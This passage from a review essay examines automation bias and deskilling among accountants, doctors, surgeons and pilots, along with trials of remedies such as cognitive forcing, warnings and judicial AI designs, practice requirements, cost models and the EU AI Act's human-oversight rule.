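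The program's explanations may even have contributed to the problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants felt reassured because they could look up the reasoning if they needed to. This differs from the white-box paradox because the accountants hardly read the explanations.

### Recovery

The firm's accountants slowly regained their skills. They studied old client files to work out how the program had reached its figures, read the tax rules and wrote their own manuals. Managers began requiring training. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was removed, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and one said she no longer had to keep looking things up.

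That is evidence against the idea, discussed in a 2025 review by Natali and colleagues, that skills lost to automation are gone for good. But the firm had help from old records that were still available, the consultants, who knew how to do the work, and the head of the unit, who was herself an expert. A profession in which everyone had used the same software for a generation might have none of these.

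It is also debatable whether the firm was wrong to use the program. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left the team unprepared. Nobody has calculated whether seven years of saved work outweighed the errors and the retraining. Keeping the program would have avoided the crisis but left the firm dependent on a supplier that could then have raised its prices.

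Experiments that take an aid away could not have produced this sequence of events, because their participants used the aid for only minutes or hours and no manager decided whether to train them. But the researchers came to the firm to study automation in general and changed their focus when they heard about the lost skills. So the case, like an accident investigation, shows that something can happen but not how often. Firms that kept up their skills, or lost them without ever needing them, would have given the researchers much less to report.

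### Doctors and electronic records

Hoff interviewed primary care doctors about electronic records and guidelines, in work that Cabitza cited in 2017. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR use can cause docs' skills to diminish*, Hoff's 2011 paper described reduced clinical knowledge, less confidence in making decisions, less trust between doctors and patients, and a tendency to treat patients as if they were all alike.

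Wilkins (2011), in *Unintended consequences of standardizing physician practice*, reports that most of the doctors interviewed knew of others who pasted the same wording, sometimes whole narratives, into the electronic records of different patients with the same condition. Some doctors left a template almost unedited because they were short of time. Those interviewed thought this had been less of a problem with paper records, when doctors had to dictate something new about each patient. They also said that specialists' notes now contained less about the individual patient, which made it harder to reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment.

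Much of this is a loss of information, not skill. A doctor who receives a vague note from a specialist may make a bad decision without having lost any skill, and would make a better one if the note improved. The copying could also erode skill if writing a note is part of how doctors think a case through, but this would need to be tested. Similarly, a doctor who follows a guideline instead of relying on personal judgement has less discretion, which is closer to what Braverman meant by deskilling, but may or may not have become worse at judging cases.

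The doctors in Hoff's study were also comparing the present with their memories of paper records. People who dislike a new system may remember the old one as better than it was.

### Surgeons who operate alone

In open surgery, trainees get practice because the senior surgeon needs them to pull and hold after making an incision, according to Axios' *AI unready* (2019). A surgeon at the console of a da Vinci robot can do the whole operation alone, and usually does, because it is faster and reduces mistakes. Matt Beane, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Axios that trainees got "10 to 20 times less practice" as a result. Most finished their training licensed to use the robot but, in Beane's view, without really knowing how.

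Beane spent two years on the research for *Shadow Learning* (2018), watching surgeons at five hospitals and interviewing people at 13 more. He saw 94 operations, which took 478 hours. The usual way of learning, by taking on more and more of each operation, still worked for open surgery but failed for robotic surgery. The small minority who became competent did so by other means, which Beane describes in an article that SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reproduces:

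- Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, and neglected the rest of their training.
- Some rehearsed on simulators and with videos. One trainee watched an hour-long recording perhaps 200 times. But the simulator often ran only on the real console, so trainees had to wait until the operating room was empty, and published videos tended to show operations in which nothing went wrong.
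- Some operated with little supervision, often against hospital policy, on cases at the limit of their ability. They were tense and nervous, and Beane thinks the struggle was what taught them.

This is a clear case of upskilling inhibition, since the trainees had no robotic skill to lose. But the cause differs from the one in the classroom and programming experiments, because the robot let the senior surgeon operate without the trainees' help rather than doing their work or giving them answers. An aid could have the same effect in an office if it let a senior lawyer finish alone what a junior used to draft, even if the junior never used the aid.

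Incentives determined how much practice trainees got. Letting a trainee take the controls slows an operation, and surgeons at prestigious hospitals were under more pressure to finish quickly. Trainees who rotated to mid-ranking hospitals, which had less time pressure and less experience with robots, got more time at the console. An experimenter who assigned students to practise with or without a machine would miss this effect.

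Early specialisation also creates a problem of the kind Bainbridge described. If a surgeon using the robot nicks a vein, the team may have to move the robot away quickly and open the patient up. Beane writes that his data "strongly suggest" that early specialists will not be ready for this. However, he does not report testing it, and he relied on senior surgeons to classify trainees as high-performing or average. A market estimate quoted by UC Santa Barbara put the number of robot-assisted operations in the United States in 2017 at more than 693,000, so even a modest shortfall in training could affect many patients.

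### Confidence and critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office and professional work. They described more than 900 tasks they had done with it and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort that took. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Many said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers to their needs.

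Sensible people would also produce this correlation between trusting the AI and thinking less about its output, so it is not necessarily a sign of automation complacency. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a polite email has good reason both to trust the result and to give it little thought. To identify complacency, the researchers would have needed to know how often the AI was wrong in each task and whether the worker noticed.

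The survey answers are also hard to interpret as measures of how much workers thought. A worker who accepted a false statement without checking it may remember the task as one that needed no critical thinking, or may remember reading the AI's answer carefully. Spending less effort could cause deskilling, but the survey can't show whether anyone had become worse at thinking critically, because nobody in it worked without the AI.

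### Clinicians who fear losing skills

The most widely quoted figures on doctors' and nurses' fears of deskilling come from the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells them software. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 American doctors and 152 nurses for the report between 11 and 14 March 2026, recruiting them through online panels. In the survey, 77% of the doctors, 70% of the nurses and 68% of the 254 patients said they were concerned about deskilling. The difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance, given the sample sizes, and the patients were almost certainly not reporting on their own clinical skills.

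The percentages don't separate mild concern from serious alarm, and the meaning of "deskilling" is unclear. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defines it as "an increasing overreliance on AI tools" that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot errors, which combines over-reliance with its supposed consequence. Doctors could have said they were concerned because they worry that colleagues accept too many wrong answers or because they worry about forgetting how to examine a patient.

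According to Healthcare Dive, Wolters Kluwer offers its own AI product for clinical decisions. This gives the company an interest in persuading hospitals that other AI tools need closer scrutiny, though it doesn't make the answers false. Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Healthcare Dive that deskilling hadn't been studied extensively among clinicians.

Concern seems to be growing. Pennic (2026), in *Wolters Kluwer Report*, reports that 53% of nurses in the previous edition feared erosion of their decision-making skills, though the question may have been worded differently. Over the same period, the share of nurses using AI at work at least once a week rose from 46% to 70%. More nurses may have noticed their skills declining, or more may just have read about the danger.

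### Why people are poor judges of their own skill

In the same survey, 73% of clinicians said they were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Ipsos didn't test them on any answers. Bonis suspects that more than the remaining quarter would struggle to do this, because an AI can cite a real and accurate study while leaving out others that point to a different treatment. Clinicians can't detect such an omission from the answer alone. However, 77% said they verify AI answers, so many may not rely on this confidence in practice.

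In studies that did include a test, people often misjudged themselves. This was true of the Turkish students who used the open chatbot, Gillen's airline pilots, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot users.

Repeating a confidence question over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an accountant rates her knowledge of tax rules at 7 out of 10, then starts using a program that never makes a mistake. A year later her reports are faultless and she rates herself at 8, although her score on a test without the program would have dropped from 80% to 65%. Then her firm removes the program. She struggles for a week and rates herself at 4, although she knows as much as she did the week before. Her rating changed both times because she was judging how her work was going rather than how much she knew.

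The real accountants behaved much like this. If someone had surveyed Amy and Sue in 2012, they would presumably have reported no concern about losing skills, and they would have been wrong. Clinicians who now say they are worried may have lost no skills, or may be checking more carefully because they worry. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues doubt that surveys are a good way to detect skill erosion, since nobody can observe it directly as it happens. They suggest that managers look for warning signs in behaviour, such as whether people can still say where a number in a report came from. When the head of the accounting unit once asked an accountant this, the accountant answered that the number came from the program.

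## Trials of remedies

Remedies for deference are easier to test than remedies for skill loss. An experimenter can change how an aid presents its advice and count how many wrong answers people accept within an hour, but finding out whether a routine preserves a skill takes months or years. Researchers have therefore tested several ways to reduce deference, while most ways to preserve skill are still proposals, or rules that nobody has evaluated in a trial.

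### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

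| | No AI | AI, ordinary designs | AI, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since it helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, it must have cost something on the rest. The averages imply that where the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If *q* is the share of cases the aid gets wrong, forcing then raises accuracy only when

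19*q* > 5(1 − *q*), so *q* > 5/24, or about 21%.

The threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that when an aid is rarely wrong, forcing may slightly lower average accuracy, even though it helps people catch the aid's remaining errors. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

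Later tests of deciding first have had mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgement first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

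In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an aid deteriorates. They told 48 doctors and final-year medical students that an AI was 96% accurate at classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants then judged 40 recordings in four blocks, in which the AI's actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

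Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had decided first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be due to chance, but it does not support requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

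Participants who decided first had already listened to the recording and formed a view, so they could not have been showing the weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the aid without looking at the evidence. Their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Forcing people to look at the evidence first is a poor remedy for this self-doubt.

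A milder version shows the advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants followed advice less when it was shown this way. When the advice was wrong, their first answer was usually correct, and they kept 84% of those correct answers. When the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, they kept the wrong answer 41% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in the ordinary way.

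Forcing designs take time, and a 30-second wait for each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. They seem to have less effect on acceptance. Buçinca's participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not like them significantly less. Participants who liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so it is risky to choose a design by asking staff which they prefer. Patients may welcome the delay. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people reading about imaginary consultations were averse to doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor consulted it only after making an independent assessment.

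### Warnings and withheld advice

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers who had no medical training. The volunteers learned to spot cancers in mammograms, some of which had a red box marking a suspicious area. In each experiment, half the volunteers read a statement praising the boxes and the other half read a warning.

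A mild warning that a wrong box was likely to make people miss a cancer had no significant effect. In the second experiment, half the volunteers read a stronger warning, which said that the boxes were often incorrect and told them to ignore them. The other half read an instruction to use the boxes. When the box was in the wrong place, volunteers given the strong warning missed fewer cancers and made fewer false alarms. When the box was right, they missed no more cancers than the others. When Kunar and Watson put cancers in only 10% of the mammograms instead of half, which is closer to real screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

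No group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from praise making people more credulous. The warning was also accurate, since by the paper's counts about 43% of the boxes were wrong in the second experiment and 80% in the third. A hospital could not honestly give the same warning about an aid that is right 95% of the time, and it would have little reason to buy an aid it told staff to ignore. Volunteers who had been told to ignore the boxes were still influenced by them.

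Developers can instead program an aid to withhold the advice most likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 259 clinicians working alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with the riskier predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

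### Cabitza's frictional and judicial designs

Cabitza uses the term "frictional AI" for designs that deliberately make a decision harder so that people reflect on it. One of these, the "judicial" design, gives users arguments for competing answers and lets them decide, as a judge does. Fregosi and Cabitza (2024), in *A Frictional Design Approach*, expect it to reduce automation bias and help people keep their skills. They acknowledge that the more convincing argument may be wrong.

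Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested the design on 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for fractured vertebrae in 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. They first diagnosed each case alone, then saw two maps of the image, one supporting each diagnosis, and answered again. Among experienced participants, accuracy on complex cases improved significantly (*p* = 0.045). The paper reports an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24, apparently 24 percentage points, and a rise in confidence. Less experienced participants benefited less, possibly because they found weighing two arguments too demanding.

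This result is promising, but the study was very small and does not show that the design reduces automation bias. Participants were also seeing each X-ray for the second time, which could have improved their answers even without help. No group received a single recommendation, so the study cannot show whether the judicial design is better than ordinary advice. The smaller benefit for novices is also a concern, because several experiments found that novices follow wrong advice most readily.

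*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a study in which medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation, then five with rival arguments. The researchers were still collecting data when they described it. They acknowledge that practice or tiredness could affect the comparison, because everyone sees the single recommendations first.

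A judicial display also loses the accuracy a reader could gain by deferring to the aid, because it doesn't reveal which answer the aid favours. In the fracture example, the reader is right on 80 of 100 films and the aid on 90, so the arguments would have to make the reader right on ten more films just to match the result of always deferring.

### Practice without the aid

The best-tested remedy for skill problems is an AI tutor that withholds answers. The one used in the Turkish classrooms avoided the open chatbot's harm to exam scores but did not raise them. This kind of tutor addresses upskilling inhibition, where relying on a tool keeps learners from acquiring a skill. No one has tested whether a similar aid would help experts keep a skill they already have.

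Employers already use other ways of making people work things out for themselves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that workers must handle alone before they get access to AI, and access in stages. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The paper cites no trials of these practices.

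For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in a simulator. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest similar sessions for trainees, with formal tests of competence. Neither letter reports a test of the idea. In their reply, the Polish researchers call for trials, first to find out whether the decline was genuine and then to develop ways to reduce it. If the AI helps doctors find more polyps, switching it off for real patients means that doctors will miss more of them, which is an argument for simulators.

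Van de Sande and colleagues want separate records of aided and unaided work, which would at least make a problem visible. Suppose doctors use AI in 90% of colonoscopies and find adenomas in 30% of those patients. If their unaided rate falls from 28% to 23%, the combined rate falls only from 29.8% to 29.3%, and a manager looking at the combined rate will probably miss the change. Even with separate records, a hospital that does few unaided colonoscopies will need a long time to tell a real decline from chance.

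### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation has tried to preserve manual skill for longer than medicine has. After the FAA's notice of January 2013, which Carr quotes, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to fly by hand. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that an audit three years later found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flight, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. In 2022 the FAA issued a non-binding circular on managing an aircraft's flight path, which advises airlines to cover manual flying in their policies and training.

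The binding rule on recent experience sets a low minimum. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck's study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, more than twice the required rate, yet they flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues.

The evidence that practice helps comes mostly from comparisons, like Haslbeck's, of pilots who already differed in recent flying practice. These comparisons suggest that recent practice matters, but they do not test the guidance. To test it, an airline would have to assign some pilots to extra manual flying and compare their later performance with that of the others.

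Pilots may also need to practise other skills more than hand-flying. In Casner's study, pilots controlled the plane fairly well without automation but struggled to navigate and to deal with failed instruments. If this is true of pilots generally, practice should include working out the plane's position and cross-checking its instruments, as well as hand-flying.

Nuclear power has stricter rules. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. One who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events. Gan and Gan report no comparison of operators with and without these requirements.

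### How much practice is worth paying for

Practice takes time away from work that the aid may do better. Singh and colleagues model an employer deciding how much to involve a worker who is less productive than the AI but takes over when it fails. In their model, involving the worker more reduces current output but preserves skill for the next failure.

Suppose a claims handler can process 50 claims a day without the AI, or 60 with regular practice. If the AI is unavailable one day in ten, the extra skill adds an average of one claim a day; if it is unavailable one day in a hundred, the skill adds a tenth of a claim. If the time spent practising reduces output by half a claim a day, practice is worthwhile only in the first case.

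Greater reliability also makes the skill harder to maintain. In the model, the share of the work that must go through the worker to keep their skill steady is

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which unused skill fades, and φ is the rate at which the worker learns from being involved. Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. With those values, the worker must handle 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The worker must do more when the AI is more reliable, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies, though the formula assumes that people learn from the AI's failures.

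In the model, the AI's capability is how good its output is when it works, and this is separate from its reliability. When workers stay with one employer, a future gain in capability doesn't change how much practice is worth paying for, because a worker's skill matters only when the AI is down. The employer then invests most in the least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. If workers can change employers, they may prefer jobs that build their skills, which gives employers another reason to offer practice, especially to the more skilled.

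Everyone in this model knows when the AI has failed. It therefore fits a system that goes offline better than one that gives plausible wrong advice. Gan and Gan model a closer case, in which people and an automated checker both look for errors, so human skill is useful even while the checker works. They simulate three organisations that each choose the cheapest mix of practice, training and errors:

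| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from assumptions, not measurements. They show how an organisation can sensibly give up practice and still be badly prepared for a failure. The organisation with the best checker misses the fewest errors over the long run (8.8%, against 15.0% with the least informative checker), but it misses by far the most when the checker first stops. Requiring this organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time would add about 15% to its costs. Without any extra practice, it could catch just over half at the start of a failure by accepting false alarms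 on 20% of sound work instead of 5%.

Retraining people only after the checker fails is a weak plan because training takes time to work. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have an effect, they must start at a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay at or above 1 throughout.

### How a staggered trial could measure skill

Gan and Gan also propose a trial of whether automated checking weakens people's ability to find errors without it. Every team would eventually receive the tool, but in random order. Researchers would test everyone with the tool switched off, before the rollout began and repeatedly afterwards. They would then compare teams that already had the tool with teams still waiting, a comparison the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

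The tests would use cases with known answers, some containing errors that the researchers had planted. They would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work scores 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.65. Someone who catches 90% with the same false-alarm rate scores about 2.93.

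Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, the standard error of the score is about 0.25. If someone goes from catching 50% of errors to 45%, the score falls by only about 0.13, so to detect a change that small, researchers would have to combine results from many people or test them repeatedly. They could also randomly assign some teams to extra training to see whether it prevents a decline.

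Random rollout would only partly separate lost skill from changes in effort, although Gan and Gan think it would separate them. It could show that the tool caused a decline in unaided work, but the decline may occur because people who have the tool try less hard when it is off. Paying for correct answers on some of the tests would help to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

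Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

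Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices on either timetable. It applies to hiring software unless the postponement has taken effect.

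Making people aware that an aid can mislead them may not be enough to protect them. Kunar and Watson's mild warning raised awareness but had no other effect, and planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their training in AI literacy.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, so requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the person checking it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

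The Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone, since it also sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management. Imperfect oversight can still be useful, as when the physicians in Chanda's study kept most of their correct answers after the model contradicted them. But neither point provides the evidence Green demands. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without it.

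Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for effective oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was good, their participants scored 81% with its help, while the AI alone scored 90%. Once the AI had deteriorated, participants using it did worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor a system's performance across many patients, because a doctor who sees one case at a time can't easily notice a gradual decline.
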